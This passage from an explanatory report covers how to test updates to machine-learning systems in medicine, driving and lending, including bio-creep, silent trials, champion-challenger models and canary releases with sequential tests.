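That exact sequence is unlikely to happen by chance, because a version that is 3 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger, because a version that is one point worse passes the 700-patient test almost half the time, and a maker that tries several such candidates has several chances to pass one.

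Statisticians call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They used a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity, and required each new version to be better on at least one.

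In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the approved one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse switched with each update, so every two updates left both lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end.

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall |
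|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against all approved versions, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against the last version failed in the first simulation, and testing against the original failed in the second.

The policy in the last row did well in both. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 rounds to 0.2. Each test uses part of this allowance, so a maker that proposes many versions faces stricter tests. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant that restores some of the allowance whenever a new version proves clearly better, and got similar results.

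These safeguards slow down good updates. When the proposals improved quickly, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with the limit on bad approvals and 77.1% with tests against the last version only.

They also depend on patients and medical practice staying much the same. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the safeguarded policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier error limits hold only for stable data. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

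The FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the latest would prevent most, but not all, of this decline. A device that improves from 70% to 80% could still slip back towards 70% in small steps, with each version within the margin of the previous one and no worse than the original. A maker can prevent this by also testing each version against the best earlier one.

### Replaying and simulating drives

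Driving software is harder to test on stored data because its output affects what happens next. Engineers can still feed a new version the recordings from a self-driving car's cameras and other sensors. This *replay* is a fair test of perception. If the old version detected a cyclist at 60 metres and the new one detects the same cyclist only at 30, that is a regression, and engineers can count such cases as a hospital counts missed tumours.

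Replaying a recorded drive stops being a valid test once the new version would have acted differently from the old one. Suppose the old version slowed down for a pedestrian at the kerb, who then stepped into the road, but the new version would have kept going at 30 miles per hour, or about 13 metres per second. In the recording the pedestrian still steps out, although a real person might have waited for a car that wasn't slowing. The camera images are also wrong, because they show the street from the old version's position.

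To continue past that point, engineers need a *simulation*, in which computer models of pedestrians and drivers respond to the car's new behaviour. The result is only as reliable as those models. If the simulated pedestrians always give way, a more aggressive version will look safe. Engineers can check for this by simulating situations the fleet has encountered on the road and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones.

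Makers also test with real cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes three basic kinds of testing at Waymo: simulation, closed courses and public roads.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
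|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each of its requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids crashes that others would cause, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive human driver |
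| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of traffic-law scenarios, and how often the car breaks important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
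| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in operation |

As part of the fifth criterion, Waymo compares the new release's predicted collision rate with those of earlier releases to look for regressions. The predictions combine actual collisions with simulated ones, in which Waymo works out how a recorded situation would have ended under other circumstances.

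However, a collision rate is an average, so it can hide new errors, as the score of 920 did. The collision-avoidance tests can hide them too, because Waymo grades scenarios in groups, and better results in some can offset worse results in others. The criteria don't require a new release to handle every scenario that the previous one handled. The scenarios may also miss a fault that appears only in an unusual interaction, such as the one behind the school-bus events.

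Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but does not publish them in the paper, so outsiders cannot tell how large a regression would stop a release. It weighs all twelve criteria together, with none formally taking priority. This lets experienced staff use their judgment, but it also means good results in one area can outweigh a warning in another. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has been enough to block a release. When it announced the criteria, Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to make release decisions.

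The specialists responsible for each method report their results to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as no driving in dense fog, a limit on the fleet's total mileage, fewer miles in some cities than in others, and a gradual rollout. These restrictions let the board expose fewer people to the new version when test results are uncertain.

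### A checklist for the comparison

A maker should set every limit below before anyone sees the results.

- Choose a fixed set of cases that every version must pass. It should cover the most dangerous foreseeable errors and every serious failure from the past, and a single failure should stop the release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change. Developers should not train on these cases.
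- Set a minimum score for each important subgroup, such as a type of scanner, an age group or a kind of road junction. Each group needs enough cases, because 45 right out of 50 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 78% to 97%.
- Limit the number of negative flips, with a stricter limit for dangerous ones, and have an expert look at each flip. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier research that set the limit either at zero or at a small constant. Zero is realistic for the must-pass cases but rarely for a whole test set. With a limit of 2% of the old version's correct answers, the update that broke 40 out of 900 would fail.
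- Compare the new version with the original, the latest and the best earlier version, all on the same cases. If the model's answers vary from run to run, run each version at least three times.

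## Running the new version in shadow mode

A new version that has passed every test on stored data can still fail on live inputs, which may arrive late, incomplete or in a different format. Running it in shadow mode can reveal such failures before anyone relies on its outputs.

### Setting up the run

The team first freezes the new version, because if the model changed during the run, the results wouldn't describe any single version. It then sends a copy of each live input to both versions, ideally before any processing. An update may change how the software crops an image or fills in a missing value, and copying the input after that step would leave the change untested. The inputs can also differ if the two versions run at different times. For example, a new version that runs overnight may receive laboratory results that arrived after the old version had to produce its output.

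*DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside a hospital's electronic records, lists two faults that a silent run can expose. The connection between the model and its data may be broken, or developers may have chosen the test group using information that isn't available when the model makes a prediction. For example, they may have left out patients who later moved to another hospital, but in live use nobody can identify those patients in advance.

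The log should record the input, the version, the time and any failure for every output. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that does this for pathology. Three institutions have used it to test EAGLE, a model that predicts from stained tissue slides whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The software labels each job with the slide and the model version, so the same result isn't counted twice when the software searches again for new slides. If the model crashes, the software can record a failed result instead of leaving a gap.

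Those gaps can make a bad version look better than it is. Suppose a new version crashes on the 50 hardest of 1,000 scans and reads 931 of the other 950 correctly. Its accuracy is 98% if the log leaves out the crashes and 93.1% if it counts them as errors. The log should also record how long each answer took, since a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the doctor has chosen a treatment.

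Next, the team prevents anyone or anything from using the new version's outputs. A hospital can store them in a database that clinical staff cannot open. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a driving mode in which the software receives sensor data but has no electronic connection to the controls. The team should test the barrier with a made-up case before the run starts, and check that the new version doesn't slow the old one when they share computers.

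A hospital also has to decide beforehand what reviewers should do if the new version finds a tumour that the radiologist missed. Most people would agree that a reviewer should speak up while the patient could still benefit. But the reviewer should record the intervention, because the new version has then affected the patient's care and the case no longer counts as a shadow-mode test.

### Reviewing disagreements and deciding when to stop

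Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they start with the cases where the two versions disagree. If a hospital takes 200 scans a day and the versions disagree on 3% of them, a four-week run produces 5,600 scans and 168 disagreements. When the question has a yes-or-no answer, exactly one version is wrong each time they disagree, so reviewers can count the errors the new version fixes and the ones it introduces (its negative flips). The reviewers shouldn't know which version gave which answer.

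The team should set the length of the run in advance. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as the new version is ahead, that lead may be due to chance. The length should depend on how many cases will have a known outcome by the end, and the run should include every site, as well as nights and weekends if the model will be used then. Even so, an error that occurs once in 50,000 scans will probably not appear in a run of 5,600.

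The team also needs to write down the pass criteria before the run. It can reuse its limits from the comparison on stored data and add a maximum share of failed or late outputs. If the new version fails, the team can fix it and start another run, but that run needs new cases because the fix will have been designed around the old ones.

In the interview study *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), one engineer also used shadow mode to estimate the effect of new model inputs, another to rule out ideas that would eventually fail, and a third to convince managers that a change was worthwhile. A run meant to persuade managers especially needs criteria that someone else has set in advance.

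### What medical silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in Nature Health in 2026 by a team led from Adelaide University, covers 75 of the 891 articles found in a search of three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025. Campanella and colleagues note that the 75 evaluations came from 16 countries and that only one, their own trial of EAGLE, seems to have tested a model on ordinary stained tissue slides.

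Nearly all the papers reported technical scores, such as the AUC or the share of a model's alarms that were correct. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against what was true of the patients in that clinic, and those checks varied in thoroughness. Such checks matter because a team can calculate an AUC from diagnosis codes in the hospital's records without anyone confirming that the codes are right. The papers also included relatively little about how staff would work with the model. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said that some trials concentrated on measures that weren't clinically useful.

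No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is working on guidance for hospitals. According to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, the group plans to identify current practice and seek international consensus, and it wants silent trials to cover human factors, law, cost and environmental impact as well as accuracy. McCradden, London and colleagues add in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025) that a hospital can use a silent trial to choose its risk thresholds, test how the model fits into daily work and check whether it is fair to local patients.

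Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI tools. She calls the silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where she used to work, an "algorithm graveyard" because so many models fail at that stage. The broad programme makes sense for a hospital's first use of a model, but it would be slow for a routine retraining, where most of the benefit would come from comparing the old and new versions case by case.

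### A silent trial that found a file-format fault

The infant kidney model, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on new patients, came from the same Toronto hospital. Its developers wanted to predict from ultrasound images which swollen kidneys would need surgery, so that other infants could avoid invasive tests. They set aside a random fifth of 1,643 kidney ultrasounds from 294 patients for testing and trained the model on the rest.

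In *The silent trial*, doctors treated patients as usual from August to December 2020 while a separate research team ran the model on the patients' ultrasound images and hid the predictions from the doctors. The first trial covered 523 kidneys, and the model classified every one as obstructed. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but it was useless for telling which kidneys were obstructed. In live use, it would have encouraged doctors to order the tests it was meant to prevent.

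The researchers first suspected the shifts in the infants' ages and in which kidney was obstructed, but giving the model this information raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then found that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Applying the original processing steps to the new images helped only when the researchers also saved the images as JPEGs and reloaded them. JPEG compression discards some detail, so the model had presumably learned to rely on patterns left by the compression.

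| Version | Test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Original, with images saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained on both sets of images | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

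The stored test could not have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same set of JPEGs as the training images. A software update that changed how a hospital saves its images could cause the same fault in a model that had worked for years.

After the repair, the researchers retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys from 202 patients. The new AUC was 0.92, apparently a complete recovery, but at the chosen threshold the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. Only about one flagged kidney in five was obstructed. That may be acceptable for a tool meant to miss almost no cases, but a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not expect so many false alarms.

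The researchers also checked the retrained model by sex, ultrasound machine and postal area. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group that included obstructed kidneys, but some groups were tiny. The 100% sensitivity for girls, for example, is based on six obstructed kidneys. A questionnaire for families showed that they did not know enough about how doctors would use the model, and the team took this into account when designing the screen doctors would see.

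### Whether hospitals repeat the trial for updates

Nobody seems to have counted how often hospitals run silent trials of model updates. Most of the literature presents a silent trial as a step between developing a model and first using it on patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations adapt or retire models in routine practice.

Some published update plans rely on stored data alone. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out such a plan for software that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. The developers will retrain it every six months, or sooner if its performance drops. They will release a new version if its AUC on recent cases held out of training is at least as high as the current version's. Testing on recent cases protects against some drift but could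 miss a fault in the live connection. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises pathology departments to assess every change of model, software or scanner and to revalidate "where warranted", which leaves them to decide which changes are large enough to need revalidation.

A second silent trial should cost much less than the first, because the hospital has already built the connection, the hidden database and the review process. If it dismantles them after launch, it loses its cheapest way of checking the next version. In the British evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the hidden results helped staff choose the software's settings and prepare its formal safety case, and an update can make both out of date.

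### Unseen software in customers' cars

Tesla described an early use of shadow mode in 2016, when it wanted its cars to brake in response to radar. On radar, an overhead sign beyond a rise in the road can look like an obstacle in the car's path. In Tesla's explanation, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted, the cars would at first only note the positions of such objects. Their computers would silently compare when they would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. Fortune (2016) reported that the cars would not act on radar until the data showed that false braking "would be rare", but Tesla did not give a figure.

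In a later letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International published in February 2018, Tesla described using shadow mode in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. New features ran in the background without operating the controls. Tesla compared them with Autopilot, the driver-assistance system already in the cars, and with customers' driving. The comparison with Autopilot is closest to a release test because it measures new software against the version in use. But the letter describes how Tesla developed features in general, and does not commit the company to testing each update this way or give a standard for passing.

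Car makers also use the term "shadow mode" for selecting training data from customers' cars, as *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes in Tesla's case. A training team wants the most unusual moments from millions of miles of driving, but a team deciding whether to release a version also needs the ordinary miles to calculate how often that version fails.

### When the software and the driver disagree

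If the software in shadow mode would have braked and the driver did not, the software may have been wrong, the driver may have been looking at a phone and avoided a crash by luck, or the driver may have seen that a pedestrian had already stopped. If the driver brakes and the software would not have, the driver may have seen a child that the software missed, or may be turning into a driveway. Somebody has to look at the recording to find out which explanation is right.

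Tesla's list of harmless objects avoided much of this problem because the objects were fixed. If ten cars pass under a sign without hitting it, the sign is not in the road, however well their drivers drove. Ten drivers going through a junction without slowing is weaker evidence that doing so is safe.

Even a clear disagreement between the new version and the car's actual driving is useful only for the first moments. If the new version would have braked at 3 metres per second squared while the real car held its speed, then after three seconds a car it controlled would be 13.5 metres behind the real one. The real car's cameras would no longer show what that car would see. Engineers face the same problem when they replay a recorded drive.

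Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, studied a way to continue a shadow test for longer. The hidden software drives a virtual car, and a program recalculates the positions of nearby objects as that car would detect them. Each virtual car runs for a limited time before the test starts a new one. A human or an earlier automated version can drive the real car, so the method also suits a driverless fleet.

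Moving the objects does not show how other drivers would have reacted. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) proposes starting a simulation from the real scene, using the surrounding drivers' intentions as estimated from the recording. This start is more realistic than an invented scenario, but what happens next still depends on the simulation. A shadow run is therefore good evidence of what the software detects and how it first reacts, but much weaker evidence of how a whole manoeuvre would end.

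### Challenger models in lending

Lenders call the model in use the champion and its possible replacement the challenger. Both score each application, but the lender acts only on the champion's decision. Within days the lender can see whether the challenger returns a score for every applicant, how many people it would approve and which groups would gain or lose. Repayment results come months or years later.

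In shadow mode, a lender never learns whether the applicants declined by its current model (the champion) would have repaid. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the champion declines 3,000. The new model (the challenger) would also approve 7,000, including some of the people the champion declined.

| | Challenger would approve | Challenger would decline |
|---|---|---|
| Champion approves | 6,500, repayment known | 500, repayment known |
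| Champion declines | 500, repayment unknown | 2,500, repayment unknown |

The choice between the models depends on the two groups of 500 applicants whom only one model approves. If 8% of those whom only the champion approves default, the lender has 40 bad loans. The lender makes no loans to the 500 whom only the challenger approves, so it can't learn by waiting whether they would have produced, say, 25 bad loans or 75.

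The problem is worse when the reason for a refusal is missing from the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives the example of staff who turn down applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, even though the model scored them well enough. Staff may approve a few of these applicants because they noticed something reassuring that they did not record. Their good repayment records would then make the whole group look safer than it is. When refusals depend only on recorded facts, statisticians can correct some of the bias by giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the declined ones.

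Fraud models have a similar gap. When the current model blocks a card payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent unless the customer complains. Without that information, the bank can't tell whether a challenger model that would have allowed the payment was right.

### Filling in the missing repayments

One remedy is *reject inference*, or estimating how declined applicants would have repaid. In Kozodoi (2019), *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, a model trained on approved loans assigns likely outcomes to declined applicants, and the lender trains a scoring model on both groups. On one real data set, this worked better than earlier methods. But the added outcomes are guesses based on approved loans, so they are poor evidence that a challenger is right about people the lender has always refused. Kozodoi recognised this problem and proposed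 a way to evaluate such methods without assigning artificial outcomes to declined applicants.

A lender can also buy credit bureau records to see whether the people it declined borrowed elsewhere and repaid. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns that this can be unrealistic for some institutions. The records also don't show whether people refused by every lender would have repaid, and a borrower who repaid a small loan from one company might not have repaid a larger one from another.

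The most direct remedy is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants the champion declines. To compare the two models, it should concentrate on those the challenger would approve. If it lends $5,000 each to 100 of them and 15 default at a loss of $3,000 each, it loses $45,000. If the other 85 loans earn $400 each, they bring in $34,000, so the experiment costs $11,000.

For that money the lender gets a rough estimate, because 15 defaults in 100 loans are consistent with a true default rate of about 9% to 23%. Making 400 loans with the same default rate would cost $44,000 and narrow the range to roughly 12% to 19%. Smaller loans would limit the losses, but they are easier to repay and might make the applicants look safer than they are. Staff must also choose the applicants at random, because choosing the ones they find most promising would bring back the original problem.

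Random approval can also harm borrowers, since those who default end up with a debt and a damaged credit record. A lender should therefore exclude anyone who clearly can't afford the loan, even though it will learn nothing about that group. Random approval also goes beyond shadow mode, because the lender approves applications that its current model would refuse, so it needs the same limits and monitoring as any other live test.

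### How people respond to new outputs

A shadow run cannot show what people will do with the new version's outputs. For example, a radiologist may ignore a correct warning because the software has raised too many false ones. The problem is greatest for products such as recommendation systems, where the user's reaction is the main measure of success. The engineers in the interview study considered such products impossible to evaluate in shadow mode because users never see the new version's recommendations.

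*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow run in a housing project. In September 2022 a model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, while the existing process continued to decide who received help with rent. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. This confirmed that the model could find people at risk, including 17 whom the existing process missed. The shadow run could not show whether help with rent would have kept those people in their homes, so the researchers planned a randomised trial.

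Hospitals can follow the same sequence. *DEPLOYR* includes a way to show a model's output for a random selection of cases, so researchers can measure the effect of using it. *AI as an intervention* also recommends leaving patient outcomes to randomized trials like this, and using the silent trial to measure something closely related that is available sooner. For an update, that might be whether scans flagged by the new version lead to a confirmed diagnosis.

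### Outcomes the old version has already changed

During a shadow run, people still act on the old version's advice, which can hide regressions. Suppose a hospital's current model warns staff about 100 patients who would all deteriorate without treatment. The staff treat them, and 60 stay well. The new version misses all 100. If the hospital judges both versions by who deteriorated, those 60 patients count as false alarms for the old version and correct answers for the new one. Only 40 of the 100 negative flips are visible, and even fewer would be if the old version's warnings had helped staff keep more patients well.

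Scotland faced this problem when it updated SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. General practitioners had been able to see version 3 scores for about a decade and could offer extra care to people with high scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records from those years (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). About 4,000 more people went on to have an emergency admission among the 50,000 whom version 4 ranked highest than among the 50,000 whom version 3 ranked highest.

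But the records also reflected any extra care that version 3 had prompted. Say people with a certain condition have a 40% risk, and extra care reduces it to 25%. Version 4 learns from the records that their risk is 25%. If it replaces version 3, their doctors may see no need for the extra care, and the risk would go back up to 40%. Testing version 4 silently beside version 3 would not reveal the mistake, because version 3 would still be prompting doctors to give the extra care.

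Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, so that anyone version 3 rates as high-risk keeps that high score. The combined score is slightly less accurate overall, and the health service has to keep running the old version. A hospital running a shadow test can also record which patients were treated because of a warning, and ask doctors to judge whether each warning was justified by the information available at the time. Their judgment is less objective than a recorded outcome, but the treatment doesn't distort it in the same way.

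### Errors that both versions make

Two versions of a model often learn from many of the same examples. If the radiologists who labelled those examples overlooked a certain kind of small tumour, both versions will probably overlook it too, and reviewers who look only at disagreements will never see these cases. In the four-week run above, the versions agreed on 5,432 scans. If both were wrong on 1% of these, such reviewers would miss all 54 errors.

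To find such errors, reviewers need to read a random sample of the scans on which the versions agree. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the true rate of shared errors is probably below 1%. They should read the scans without seeing either version's answer, because they may take the agreement as confirmation. A shared error is not a regression, so it does not by itself favour the old version, but the maker may need to fix it before releasing either version more widely.

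## Releasing to a small fraction first

Unlike a shadow run, a canary release shows how clinicians, drivers or customers respond to a new version, but its mistakes then affect some people. The maker has to learn as much as possible from a group small enough to limit the harm.

### Choosing what to divide

The maker first chooses the unit of release, meaning whatever receives either the old version or the new one. Web companies usually assign users or devices at random. Medicine, driving and finance have several possible units.

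| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Both versions work with the same staff and equipment | Staff see two versions side by side and may confuse them |
| Hospital | Staff have only one version to learn | Hospitals differ, and a maker may have few of them |
| Vehicle | Old and new versions drive the same streets | Cars on different versions can get in each other's way |
| City | Local police and support staff deal with one version | Roads, weather and traffic laws differ between cities |
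| Account | A lender or bank has many, and can easily choose at random | Two similar customers may get different decisions on the same day |

The two groups also have to stay separate. If a lender assigned each application to a version at random, someone whom the new version refused could reapply and get the old one, so the lender should assign each person to a single version. Google describes a similar problem in web services, where the new version's answer to one request changes the user's next request, which the old version may then handle.

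A maker can limit what the new version does as well as how many people it reaches, as trading firms in the EU must.

### The first group and its control

Makers often release an update first where it is convenient, such as at the most eager hospital or in the city nearest their engineers. This makes close supervision easier, but the results may not hold elsewhere, because the most eager hospital may also have the newest scanners and the most patient staff. Relying on volunteers creates a similar problem, because drivers who sign up for early software may watch it more carefully than others would.

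As a reasonable compromise, a supplier can run the update at a convenient site for a few days to look for crashes and obvious errors, then choose the next sites at random within each important type of site. If 10 of its 40 hospitals use an older scanner, the supplier could pick one hospital from those 10 and three from the other 30. Four hospitals are still too few for random selection to balance every difference, so the supplier should check how they differ from the rest before releasing the update to them.

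A canary release needs a control group that stays on the old version over the same period. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this and notes that random assignment lets engineers attribute a change in performance to the software. The control group can be a random sample of those still on the old version, which is easier to compare if it is about as large as the canary group.

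Google's automated system, described in ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018), checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either is healthy. This comparison can miss a problem when the groups share resources. Suppose a new version marks far too many scans as urgent, and radiologists read scans from both groups in one queue. Patients in the control group will wait longer too, so the comparison may show little difference. Google therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a maximum waiting time.

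Known differences between the units can also hide an update's effect. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that adjusting for such differences clearly shortened a canary test on streaming devices. A hospital could adjust in the same way for patients' ages or the type of scanner.

When an update is released hospital by hospital, the maker can let sites switch in a random order, a few at a time, so that each site serves as a control until it switches. Trial statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. Because more sites use the new version in later months, the analysis has to separate the update's effect from anything else that changed over time.

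### What a small fleet can miss

A hypothetical company runs 3,000 robotaxis and gives an update to 150 of them. In two weeks, these cars meet 300 situations of a certain kind, such as a fire engine stopped across a lane. The new version mishandles one such situation in 500, so the chance that the company sees no failures is (499/500)³⁰⁰, or about 55%. If it then releases the update to the whole fleet, which meets these situations at the same rate per car, the cars will fail about six times a week.

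The *rule of three* says that if *n* independent cases produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A version that failed at a rate of 3/*n* would have only about a 5% chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure. After 300 situations without a failure, the company can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, but the fault in this example occurs in only 1 in 500.

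An intermediate step helps a great deal. The table shows two weeks at each size, with the same invented fault.

| Cars on the new version | Relevant situations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Failure rate that a clean result would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 300 | 0.6 | 45% | Above 1 in 100 |
| 600 | 1,200 | 2.4 | 91% | Above 1 in 400 |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 12 | Almost 100% | Above 1 in 2,000 |

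The fault has about a 5% chance of going unnoticed through the first two steps. If nobody stopped the release, the cars would fail three times on average during those four weeks, compared with 24 times if the company had updated the whole fleet at the start.

These figures assume that the company notices every failure. A car that drives around a fire engine badly but hits nothing may produce no complaint and no crash report. The company therefore has to find and review the relevant situations in its recordings, since failures may have occurred even if none were reported.

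It takes far more cases to tell two low failure rates apart. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 1 case in 10,000 and the new one in 2. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of cases in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and the required sample is about 185,000 cases per group. A hospital that ran the new version on 200 scans a day would need two and a half years to reach that number. A larger control group helps only a little. If 5% of cases went to the new version and the rest served as the control, the new version would still need about 127,000 cases.

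A canary release therefore catches frequent faults well but is poor at measuring rare ones. For rare and dangerous errors, the maker has to rely more on targeted tests before release and on investigating each failure it sees. If a car drives into a closed road because the new version misread a barrier, the company can stop the release without waiting for a statistical test.

### Why 2,000 patients can count as 180

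The rule of three and the formula above assume independent cases. Patients at one hospital aren't independent, because they share the same scanners, staff and local habits. Statisticians measure this with the *intra-hospital correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. With *N* patients in total, *m* at each hospital and a correlation of *r*, the patients carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

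*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose a supplier tries an update on 2,000 patients, 500 at each of four hospitals, and the correlation between patients at the same hospital is only 0.02. The 2,000 patients then count as about 180 independent patients, or 2,000/(1 + 499 × 0.02). Adding more patients at the same hospitals barely helps, since four hospitals with this correlation can never count as more than 200 independent patients. The same 2,000 patients spread evenly over 40 hospitals would count as about 1,010.

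This reduction applies when the supplier compares hospitals on the new version with hospitals on the old one, or estimates how the new version will do at hospitals in general. If each hospital instead uses both versions and assigns patients to them at random, the hospital's peculiarities affect both groups and largely cancel out. The comparison is then much more precise, but results from four hospitals are still weak evidence about a fifth with different equipment.

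Likewise, if the 150 robotaxis meet most of their 300 situations on the same few streets, and the fault depends on street layout, the chance of missing it is higher than 55%. A company can estimate the correlation from the old version's records before it decides how many sites or districts it needs.

### Checking the results every day

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the team uses it once, at a time fixed in advance. Each extra look makes it more likely that random variation will be mistaken for a real difference. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% with ten evenly spaced looks and about 25% with 20. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers ran one-time tests repeatedly in the hope of catching faults early. The researchers warn that false alarms create manual work and slow down releases. A team that has investigated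 several false alarms may also start to dismiss real alarms.

The team needs to check results before the trial ends, because otherwise the first group would stay exposed to a version that was plainly worse. *Sequential tests* allow this while keeping the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit, however often the team checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops such tests for canary releases, using counts of errors and of successful actions.

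In a simple case, the canary and control groups are the same size. If the two versions are equally good, each new failure is as likely to come from one group as from the other. If the new version fails twice as often, each failure has a two-thirds chance of coming from the canary group. The team starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 4/3 (two thirds divided by one half) for each failure of the new version, and by 2/3 (one third divided by one half) for each failure of the old one. It stops the release if the score reaches 20.

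If the versions are equally good, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eleven failures in a row by the new version would bring it to 20. If the new version fails twice as often as the old one, the score will take about 55 failures on average to reach 20, roughly as many as the team would expect in the fixed test with 185,000 cases per group. If it fails five times as often, about 18 failures are enough, so the team stops worse versions after fewer failures.

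The method of Lindon and colleagues compares the whole range of results instead of only the average. Their example is the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. An update can leave the average delay unchanged while a few users, often those with slow connections, wait far longer. An update to hospital software could similarly delay urgent scan results for a few patients without changing the average wait.

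If the new version is good, a test that stops only when it finds harm might never end. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. This rule also gives the team a maximum number of cases to plan for. The team should still set a minimum duration, because a test that ends after a few days may not include a weekend.

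### Widening the release and stopping it

Before the first step, the maker should write down the size of every step, the number of relevant cases each must include, the measures it will track, the limit for each measure, and who decides whether to continue. The number of cases matters more than the number of days, because two quiet weeks may include too few emergencies to justify widening the release.

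Google recommends judging a canary by perhaps no more than a dozen measures. It also recommends running only one canary at a time, because overlapping releases can distort each other's results. Its engineers start with a small group and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and add less certain measures when the group is larger. They also warn against measures that cover a longer period than the canary. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the team judges it by errors over the past hour, a fault from before the release can make the new version look bad.

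In health care, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends tracking changes in treatment, delays in the clinic's work and patients' outcomes as well as the model's performance. This can reveal, for example, that doctors have ordered more biopsies since the update even though the model's accuracy looks the same.

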